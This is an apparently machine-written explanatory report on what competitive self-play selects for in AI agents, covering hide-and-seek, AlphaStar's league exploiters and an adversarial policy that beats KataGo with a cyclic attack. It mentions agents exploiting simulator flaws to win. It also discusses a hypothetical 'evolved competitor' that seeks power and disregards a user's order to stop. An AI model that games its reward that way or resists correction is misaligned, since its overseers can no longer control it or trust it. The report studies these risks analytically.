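# What competitive self-play training selects for in AI agents

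## Self-play, autocurricula and the question they raise

In competitive self-play, an AI agent learns a game by playing against current or past versions of itself. Programmers have used this method since at least the 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way and became the first program to play it about as well as human experts. Later systems used self-play to master Go, chess and poker, and then fast-moving video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2. No one has to design a series of lessons for the agent, because its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the task hard.

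An agent trained this way earns its reward by beating rivals. It may learn only to win the games it plays, or it may also acquire lasting tendencies to exploit, deceive or hoard. Those tendencies would matter a good deal in a general agent that people meant to put to work. This report is about which outcome to expect, and under which conditions.

### How an agent learns from playing itself

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent receives an observation (the position on a board, say), takes an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. One run from start to finish, such as a whole game, is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on its observations. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts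 the network to make actions that led to high reward more probable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training therefore pushes the policy to increase reward, but the formula doesn't imply that the agent wants reward.

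In self-play, the same policy plays both sides. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the two results always cancel, so the policy's average score is zero however well it plays. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy can still learn if training treats each side in turn as the learner and holds the opponent's moves fixed, as if they were part of the environment. Each side's update credits only that side's own result, even though both sides are one network. The update makes winning moves more probable against the current opponent. The improved policy then plays both sides, which makes the next round harder.

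An agent learns most from games that either side could win, and playing a copy of itself provides such games at every level of skill. A beginner who played only grandmasters would never win, and so would never get a reward signal to learn from, as Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. A very weak opponent is little better, since almost any move beats it.

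Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested the idea on simulated bodies with jointed limbs. In their sumo game, an agent won 1,000 points for knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser lost as many. From this and three other simple contests, the agents learned to duck, tackle, block and fool their opponents, though the researchers had written no specific reward for many of these skills. Even in self-play, however, designers have to arrange for the difficulty to match the agents' ability. A body that flails at random almost never wins, so for roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training the researchers also rewarded the agents for basics such as standing and moving forward. Training each agent against its newest opponent went badly because one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training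 against randomly chosen older versions worked much better.

### The problem problem

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the AI company DeepMind, makes the broader case for learning among rivals. It starts from the premise that an agent becomes only as clever as its tasks require. A researcher who wants a more capable agent must therefore keep building richer tasks, which is slow work similar to designing video games. The paper calls this bottleneck the "problem problem".

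Its example is a player alone at a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it by trial and error has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the black territory and each player can counter the other's plans. The result is the game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia. All the added difficulty comes from the other player, since the board is the same.

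Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. New challenges arise because other learning agents keep adapting. Suppose one player has learned the best reply to an opponent's strategy A. When the opponent shifts to strategy B, the old reply stops working, and the first player must find a new one and learn to carry it out move by move. That success gives the opponent a reason to change. Neither player has to be curious for this to happen. Each keeps doing whatever currently earns the most reward, and explores new behaviour because the best option keeps changing. The standard demonstration is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two simulated teams drove each other through a series of tricks and counter-tricks.

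An autocurriculum can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a population may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, relearning the same three strategies each time. Forgetting has a similar effect in bigger games, because an agent that forgets how to counter an old strategy becomes vulnerable to it again. This is another reason successful self-play systems keep many varied past opponents. Leibo and colleagues thought self-play seemed able to keep producing novelty in games as large as chess and Go. They cite DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which rediscovered several opening patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations.

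Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, were less hopeful about pure contests. They argue that in two-player win-or-lose games, the range of sensible policies narrows as agents improve, leaving a small set that beat one another in a cycle. The agents then encounter little that is new. The paper looks instead to settings with more players, where relationships and groups can form. If the argument is right, two-player contests alone are unlikely to produce a general agent, and the behaviour these contests reward is a poor guide to what a richer training environment would reward.

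### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to negotiate about. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and some outcomes are better for everyone than others.

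The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the police question two suspects, each of whom can confess or lie. If both lie, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves seven. If only one confesses, that suspect serves one year and the other serves eight. Whatever the other suspect does, confessing saves a year (one instead of two, or seven instead of eight), so a suspect who cares only about their own sentence confesses. Two suspects who reason this way serve seven years each when they could have served two. If the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy can depend on what happened before, so each player can cooperate as long as the other does.

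It is easy to mistake one kind of game for the other. The sumo contest of Bansal and colleagues was not strictly zero-sum, though it looks like a pure duel, because both wrestlers lost 1,000 points if they drew and so shared an interest in avoiding a draw.

Mixed-motive games also produce autocurricula, and these need not be arms races. Leibo and colleagues describe a common pasture that every herder has reason to overgraze. The group can save it by punishing those who take too much, but punishing is a burden that each herder would rather leave to the others, so solving one cooperation problem creates another. Such a sequence puts pressure on agents to organise and police one another, as well as to outwit one another. Knowing that an agent was trained among other agents is therefore not enough to determine what the training rewarded; one also has to look at the payoffs.

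### What an agent can do, what it does in the game, and what it is like

People who worry about competitive training and people who dismiss the worry often interpret the same behaviour in a game differently. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between an agent's capability, strategy and disposition.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, sacrifices chess pieces for a better position in ways that surprise human players. Its capability is the skill of judging when a sacrifice will work, and its strategy, meaning what the policy does in the game that trained it, includes making the sacrifice. These sacrifices are not evidence that AlphaZero is ruthless, though a person who sacrificed subordinates so readily to get ahead might deserve to be called that. Ruthlessness is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way that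 also shows in situations unlike those of training. AlphaZero's policy only takes in board positions and outputs moves, so no one can place it in a situation where it might spare somebody to its own disadvantage.

The question becomes meaningful and testable for an agent that can act in many settings. For example, an agent might learn to seize food in a simulated world where hungry rivals take whatever it leaves. Researchers could then move it to a world with plenty of food and no rivals. If it stops seizing food, the seizing was a strategy suited to the old game. If it continues even though seizing gains it nothing, training has left a more lasting tendency. The test requires a new world because both agents would behave the same way in the original one.

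In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes AIs that pursue power as a means to other goals from AIs that pursue it for its own sake. This distinction does not exactly match the one between strategy and disposition. An agent could seek power purely as a means and still seek it in every setting it entered, because power is useful for most things. By the definition used here, that would be a worrying disposition, even though the agent placed no value on power itself.

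The central question is how close competitive self-play brings an agent to either of two poles. An *evolved competitor* is an agent whose lasting motives are those that helped its predecessors beat rivals. An *assistant* is an agent that reliably does what the people it works for want and accepts their correction. Skill at competing doesn't show which kind an agent is, since an assistant might bargain hard for its user or play superb chess on request. An evolved competitor might also be helpful for as long as helping served it. The two behave differently when the user says stop, or when the agent could gain at the user's expense. Many possible agents are neither, including a program like AlphaZero, which does nothing outside its games.

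### Why anyone expects a competitor

The worry comes largely from humans, the one case of general intelligence that everybody agrees on. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that the main pressure on human intelligence came from other humans, a process that Leibo and colleagues treat as an example of an autocurriculum. On this account, people gained by manipulating others in their group and climbing its hierarchy. As their companions became cleverer, they had to become cleverer too, until anatomy allowed no larger brain. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo (2021) finds it plausible that competition with other humans also drove much of our deceit, manipulation and hunger for power, and that agents trained among rivals could acquire the same traits.

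One reader replied under the essay that honesty arose the same way. The reply has force, because the history that produced liars also produced people who keep promises and punish cheats. Leibo and colleagues themselves describe a process of "self-domestication", in which early human groups killed or punished their most aggressive members and so bred a more tolerant species. The human case supports the claim that living among rivals shapes lasting motives, but it is much weaker evidence about which motives different rivals, under different rules, would produce.

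### A path partly taken

The strongest AI systems of 2026 begin as language models, neural networks that first learn to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and only afterwards learn from reward. Any tendencies such a model has before it learns from reward come from that text, not from competition with other agents. Around 2019 it was reasonable to guess that general AI would instead develop in simulated worlds full of other agents, so the question is partly about an approach the field did not take.

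David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, is among those who have stayed on that path. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April and that three of its new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Reinforcement learning does not require an opponent, so the company's commitment to it does not show how much its agents will compete.

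Competition has meanwhile returned as an extra stage of training for language models. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon through AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists competitive games such as poker among the ways to teach reasoning when good data is scarce. Training this way is attractive because a game engine decides who won, so no human has to grade the answers, and the supply of games never runs out.

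In the current form of the method, Li and colleagues had a language model write new zero-sum games, which gave them 29 families of games in all. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned by imitating a larger model that played these games against itself, and its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5. The small model then played against itself for reward, which added 2.4 points and brought the score to 64.9, so most of the gain came from imitation. The benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and the tracking of objects and states. They measure capability, and a model with the motives of either pole could get the same score.

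## How opponents create new tasks in hide-and-seek

A benchmark score measures what an agent can do, but shows little about how it came to win its games. Watching agents in a world that allows many actions beyond those directly rewarded helps explain this. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in such a world, a physics simulator containing boxes and ramps.

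### The rules

Each team has one to three agents. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' line of sight, and the seekers try to keep the hiders in view. Immovable walls divide the play area, and the layout changes from game to game. Agents can move, drag nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Every game starts with a preparation phase, when the hiders can run away or rearrange the objects while the seekers cannot move. Nobody earns any reward during this phase. After that, each hider receives +1 whenever all the hiders are out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The game is therefore zero-sum between the teams, apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, and teammates share every gain and loss. Agents receive no direct reward for moving or locking boxes and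 ramps.

One neural network plays both hider and seeker. Each agent runs its own copy, with its own observations and memory, so teammates cannot directly access one another's plans. According to OpenAI's post about the experiment, the training used the same algorithms as its Dota 2 system.

### Six phases

At first the seekers learned only to chase the hiders, who learned only to run away. Running is a poor defence, because the whole team loses its reward if one hider is visible.

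After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them in place. Chasing no longer worked, since the boxes blocked the seekers' view and the seekers could not unlock them.

But the forts had no roof, and after another 75 million games the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn a defence. They dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building their fort.

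Baker and colleagues originally took this to be the final strategy. But after about 380 million total games, the seekers learned to use the locked ramps, which they couldn't move but could still climb. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" on it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't on the ground, and any box it is gripping moves with it. Bowen Baker told the news site Inverse that this was probably the team's biggest surprise. In the sixth and last phase, the hiders locked every box before they sheltered, so the seekers could no longer surf.

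The order of these phases is the best evidence that the opponents were setting the tasks. Moving a ramp to the edge of the play area takes up preparation time and doesn't help the hiders until the seekers have learned to climb ramps. Locking spare boxes doesn't help either until the seekers have learned to surf on them. The objects and rules stayed the same from the first phase to the last, but the opponents changed which actions were worth learning.

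The sequence depends on the training setup. Agents trained on smaller batches of experience did not reach the ramp defence within the number of games OpenAI allowed, and fewer phases appeared when the researchers varied the game less between episodes. The game counts are also approximate. The paper places the ramp defence at about 110 million games in its description of the phases, but at 132.3 million in a separate measurement.

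The phases would not have been visible from the reward alone, either. The hiders' average reward kept falling after the first forts appeared, probably because teams of one or two hiders took longer to learn to build them.

### What the training selected

The most obvious result of the training was tool use. To test whether tool use required opponents, Baker and colleagues put agents in the same kind of world without a contest and rewarded them for exploring, an approach called intrinsic motivation. In one version, the program counted how often an agent had encountered each situation and rewarded rare ones. When situations were defined only by the positions of the boxes, agents moved the boxes around, but with no apparent purpose. When the definition included everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, they did even less that looked meaningful with the objects.

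This comparison supports the view that competition gave the agents a use for the objects. It is weaker evidence that competition is the better training method in general, because the researchers judged the behaviour partly by whether people could recognise a purpose in it, and hide-and-seek happens to reward building shelters, which have a purpose people can recognise.

The hiders also learned to divide their work. Because the preparation phase is short, several hiders could each fetch a box, or pass objects to one another, and finish a fort that one hider could not have finished in time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. That is well short of double or triple, though the number of boxes in the game limits how many a team can lock. The reward is enough to explain the cooperation, since any hider left in view lowered the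 reward of all the others.

The hiders learned to deny objects to the seekers, which is the behavior most relevant to the worry about evolved competitors. They locked ramps they had no use for and boxes that were not part of any fort. In a person, this might look like hoarding or spite. The hiders benefited only by preventing the seekers from using these objects, whereas an agent that seizes food can eat it. In variants of the game that included food, the hiders also learned to trap the seekers.

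Training also rewarded agents for winning by exploiting flaws in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the hiders always won by running away forever until the researchers added boundaries.

### What carried over to other tasks

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything useful outside the game. They continued its training on five new tasks, each with its own reward, and compared it with two others: a network that started from scratch and one that had first trained on exploration bonuses. The tasks were:

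- counting objects that move out of sight to the left or right
- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites
- building a shelter around a fixed cylinder

The hide-and-seek network learned faster and reached a higher reward on three of the five tasks: returning after locking a box, locking boxes in order and placing boxes on sites. The margins were small. On counting, it did slightly worse than the network trained to explore. On shelter building, it matched that network's final performance but took longer to reach it, even though it had already built many shelters. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' skills being entangled with the game in which they learned them, so further training can't easily separate out the useful part. Later phases of the game also added little. On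 the tasks that involve moving objects into place, a network from the chasing phase, before the agents built any forts, transferred about as well as one from the end of training.

Even the skill of building shelters hardly transferred outside the game, so there is little reason to assume that a motive did. The five tests could not have detected a motive, because each supplied a new reward and measured how quickly the network learned to earn it. To look for one, researchers would have to put a trained hider among boxes with no seekers, before training it on any new reward, and see whether it still locked everything.

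The same network plays both roles, so it learns to seal forts as a hider and to break into them as a seeker. Because its behavior depends on its role, it can't have acquired a general preference for closed forts or for open ones. It could still have acquired a tendency common to both roles, such as controlling objects that an opponent might use, but strategies that earned reward in the game fully explain the results.

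### Do arms races keep producing novelty?

Baker and colleagues call the strategy space of their game "inherently bounded" and think agents are unlikely to get beyond the six phases unless someone extends the environment. A likely reason, given the rules, is that once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have no movable objects left to use in a counter-strategy.

*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with one hider and one seeker, who take turns. A pretrained model controls each by writing short programs, and after every round of five games, each side writes down lessons for the next. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. Comparing these numbers with the millions of games in OpenAI's original experiment doesn't measure learning efficiency, because the model's training data already covered the uses of walls and ramps, and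 may have included accounts of that experiment. But the two strategies *AgentGarten* highlights, blocking an entrance and climbing in by ramp, are ones the 2019 agents had also found. A learner with far more knowledge began with the same strategies, as one would expect if the game itself does much to determine which strategies are worth using.

An arms race that never ran out of new strategies would be *open-ended*. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, use a definition with two parts. Suppose an observer has watched a process up to time t and has built a model Mₜ to predict its later products, and let L be the size of the model's error. The process is novel if, for any later product A, there is a still later product B that the model predicts worse:

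E[L(Mₜ, A)] < E[L(Mₜ, B)]

It is learnable if an observer who watches for longer, up to some later time s, predicts B better:

E[L(Mₛ, B)] < E[L(Mₜ, B)]

Random noise fails the second condition, because watching more of it doesn't help. An endless cycle of rock, paper and scissors fails the first, because someone who has seen the whole cycle will see nothing new. Sheth and colleagues point out that a safety test of an open-ended system can go out of date as the system changes. In a bounded game, researchers can hope to run the training to its end and examine the result.

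Researchers can study this question in richer games by having language models write the competitors. One such game is Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a computer memory and compete to crash one another. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify warriors. In each round, they searched for a warrior that did well against all the previous champions, then added the winner to the list.

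When the search ran for a single round, against one fixed opponent, it produced specialists. For 96.3 per cent of 294 human-written warriors, it found at least one program that could win or draw, but the average program did so against only 27.9 per cent. Further rounds made the programs more general. Across 96 runs from different starting points, later champions beat or tied a larger share of human-written warriors they had never faced.

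The champions' results against human-written warriors also grew more similar across separate runs, and changed less with each round. Some of the slowing is built into the method, because each new champion makes up a smaller part of a growing list of opponents, but that doesn't explain why separate runs should converge on similar behaviour. The convergence is weak and only shows up statistically over many runs, but it is some evidence against endless novelty. Keeping all the old champions as opponents, instead of only the latest, also cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent. These cycles can look like novelty, but removing them didn't provide a lasting source of new behaviour.

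The programs' code remained as varied as before. Competition selects for what a program does, and very different code can do the same thing.

Varied code is therefore weak evidence of new strategies. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models revise competing programs in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. A model's programs from repeated tournaments against the same opponent grew less similar to one another with every round. Yet the models seldom recovered after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the eight, won 71 per cent of its rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. Even a model that adapts well would show some of this drop, because losses come disproportionately against strong opponents, which are also likely to win the next round.

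*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compares plain competition with competition plus a rule that favours novelty, using a pursuit game called Car Tag. A fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile evader, and a language model writes the program for each. Plain competition produced strong programs but explored a smaller range of them. The broadest set of good programs came from a version that kept an archive, added any program that was new in kind, and made similar programs compete for a place. Some of the best programs' strength came from the language model's existing knowledge, since it wrote good pursuers without any feedback from the games. Dharna and colleagues attribute the narrowness of ordinary self-play to its single goal of winning, which rewards exploration only when it soon leads to wins. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*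 (2026) draws a similar contrast between finding the most robust solution, as self-play tries to do, and finding all the ways to beat an opponent. League training, the method behind DeepMind's StarCraft II agents, also deliberately adds variety through the opponents it trains.

Competing agents can keep changing their strategies without doing anything an observer hasn't seen before. In the combat game of *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), defenders spread out in response to attackers who approached from the flanks. When the attackers changed their approach, the defenders concentrated their fire, and the two sides continued to respond to each other in a cycle. The other side's development soon stalled when the researchers stopped one side from adapting, so an opponent that keeps adapting seems necessary to keep strategies changing.

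Each side's fitness also has to depend on how well its opponent does. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) evolved written rules for two factions of language-model agents. In a grid world where each faction's fitness was its own score, the two factions' results were statistically unrelated. A measurable arms race began only when fitness was a faction's own score minus its opponent's. In a separate game about contributing to a common fund, cooperators and free-riders evolved in alternation for 30 generations. Both sides' scores rose, then settled into a stable balance at 0.777 and 0.782.

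Conversational self-play between language models can stall much earlier. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a negotiation game. Its reward rose and its games grew longer, as if it were learning normally, but its win rate against a fixed outside model fell. The games had begun ending the same way almost every time. The training algorithm updates the model according to the difference between the reward in one game and the average reward for that role. If every game ends alike, that difference is zero and the model has nothing to learn from, even though its opponent is a copy of itself.

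Related problems arise when one copy of a model sets questions and another answers them. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that the questions can look varied while exercising the same reasoning skills, or return to types that the model covered in earlier rounds. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), stagnation set in early, and standard measures of word variety did not detect it. The researchers suspect that a game's rules provide a structure that open language lacks, because they fix the legal moves and the objective. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites work in which such training collapses unless something controls which data enter it and ties the reward to an outside standard.

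Wang and colleagues restored learning by changing the algorithm so that, when nearly all games ended alike, it gave less credit for the common outcome and more for rare ones. The model's average win rate in negotiation against three outside models rose to 32 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the best of the other self-play methods they tested. The model still played against a copy of itself, but the renewed variety depended on a rule the researchers had added to the contest.

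## How StarCraft league training finds and exploits weaknesses

Plain self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent can keep learning to beat its latest opponent without getting any better at the game.

Such cycles are a serious problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, each seeing only what their own units can see. Its units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind designed the training method for its StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, largely around this problem. The method, called league training, trains some agents to find weaknesses in others.

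### Choosing opponents

An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains an agent against all its past versions, each chosen equally often. An agent that has moved from A to C therefore still practises against A. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all these versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in these games is a strategy no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each move a third of the time.

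DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two drawbacks. The agent wastes many games on opponents it beats almost every time. It can also ignore a strong but rare counter-strategy, because losing to one opponent in a hundred barely lowers its average win rate.

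AlphaStar therefore used *prioritised* fictitious self-play, which draws difficult opponents more often. If x(B) is the learner's current win rate against a stored opponent B, the probability of drawing B is

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where the sum runs over every stored opponent C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, and a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

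For example, suppose p = 2 and the learner has win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three stored opponents. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by that total gives the first opponent about 1 per cent of the games, the second 28 per cent and the third 71 per cent. Fictitious self-play would give each opponent a third of the games.

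The weighting pushes the agent to improve its worst result instead of its average. An agent that always beat 99 opponents and always lost to the hundredth would have an average win rate of 99 per cent, but under this rule it would play only the hundredth until it began to win.

Agents learn little from opponents they cannot beat, so AlphaStar gave struggling agents the weighting x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near their own level. In the example, this weighting would give the three opponents 18, 50 and 32 per cent of the games.

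To compare these methods, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter training on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the resulting agents by Elo, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Plain self-play did surprisingly well, at 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious self-play and 1,273 for the prioritised version. But the plain self-play agent forgot more, winning only 46 per cent of games, on average over training, against whichever of its past versions it did worst against. An even mix of plain self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play raised that figure to 71 per cent and had the highest rating, 1,540.

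### Main agents and exploiters

The full league contained three types of agent. Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the pool of opponents. Some agents were also reset to a network that had only learned to imitate human play.

| Agent | Purpose | Opponents | When it adds a copy | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Beat everyone | Current main agents (35% of games); all stored players, the hardest most often (50%); past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
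| Main exploiter | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Current main agents, with practice against their earlier copies while it wins less than 20% of games | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league | All stored players, the hardest most often | On beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

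Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents cannot stop. Other players may beat the attack easily, but it only has to work against the main agents. Once the exploiter wins more than 70 per cent of its games, the league adds a copy of it to the pool and resets the exploiter to the version trained to imitate human players. Because the main agents have a low win rate against the copy, the weighting matches them with it more often until they learn a defence, and the next exploiter then has to find a different weakness.

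DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post accompanying the paper, compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing the player's flaws. The comparison describes the designers' purpose, but an exploiter gets the same reward for a win as a main agent does and no reward for helping. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types of agent differ only in which opponents they face, when they add copies of themselves to the league and how often they reset.

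The league's designers made some agents exploiters so that the main agents would become harder to exploit, which does not show that competition turns agents in general into exploiters. A main exploiter also loses everything it has learned each time it is copied, so it does not develop over the whole run as the main agents do. DeepMind trained the main agents, which it entered against humans, to beat a wide range of opponents and to have as few weaknesses as possible.

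### What the league achieved

The run trained 12 agents, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players. On the game's official server, the final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

In the shorter experiments, a league with only main agents produced an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's Elo formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three. The test opponents included early league exploiters from the full run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against exploiters.

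Other evidence also suggested that the main agents were becoming more robust. As the full run continued, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies from outside the league. But a main exploiter had at most 4 billion steps before its next reset, so its failures show only that weaknesses had become hard to find in that time. A longer search might still have found one.

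Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's matches against humans did not directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not easily study it and return with a plan. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost a five-game series to an earlier version, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### The part played by human games

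AlphaStar learned from human games as well as from competition. Every agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84 per cent of rated players before it had played any games for reward. During the competitive stage, each agent also received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents earned extra reward for following an opening or choice of units taken from a human game.

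AlphaStar needed help from human games because StarCraft strategies take thousands of correct actions to carry out. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. Human games gave AlphaStar workable versions of many strategies, and a penalty for departing from human play kept it from abandoning them.

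Without any human data, the agents reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Agents trained only to imitate human play reached 936. Adding competitive training after imitation raised the rating only to 1,020. A penalty for straying from the imitated play raised it to 1,400, and extra rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540, the rating of the full setup. Most of the gain over imitation alone therefore depended on keeping the agents close to human play.

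Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent later met a similar difficulty when they rebuilt the league with about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's capacity for processing training data (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *TStarBot-X*). Their agents also began as imitations of human players, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units. The league included exploiters, but they explored too little to find many weaknesses.

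Han and colleagues restored variety by starting some exploiters from networks that had each imitated a particular human strategy. They also wrote rules to teach the main agent basic facts about the game, such as which units counter which. The agent beat two players from the top human league 7–0 and 4–1.

AlphaStar started from human games, so it is poor evidence about what competition would produce from scratch. Current language models also start from human examples. If AlphaStar's main agents had something like a disposition, it could have come from the human games as easily as from the league.

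### Beating a superhuman Go program

AlphaStar's exploiters attacked agents that were still learning and could develop a defence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an opponent against a finished program, KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned mainly through AlphaZero-style self-play. Earlier work had found such opponents for Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers, but those agents were not very skilled. KataGo plays far better than any human, so a lack of skill could not explain a defeat.

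The attacking agent, called the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win. KataGo did not learn from these games.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

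A new adversary, trained against the corrected version of KataGo, found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. This attack, called the cyclic attack after the ring, won 97 per cent of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 continuations before each move, which is more than enough to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move, the attack won 72 per cent of 50 games.

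The adversary beats KataGo, which beats amateur Go players, who beat the adversary. This is the same kind of cycle as A, B and C, at a level of skill where some researchers had expected cycles to mostly disappear. Training to beat one fixed opponent produced an extreme specialist, much like the Core War programs that Kumar and colleagues evolved against a single rival.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two free stones in each game when beating KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according to now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Pelrine and Shin played versions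 of KataGo that were years apart, but the difference shows how much knowing a weakness can help a player.

Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already removed the easy exploits, because a copy that found one would keep winning with it until its opponent learned to defend. The ring is harder to discover this way because both copies fail to recognise it as weak, so neither has a reason to steer the other into making one. KataGo's copies therefore seldom tried this attack, and KataGo got little practice defending against it.

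### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different form of the attack. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's main developer, writing as lightvector, had noted that an early defended version improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. An attacker could still win by making the ring inescapable many moves earlier.

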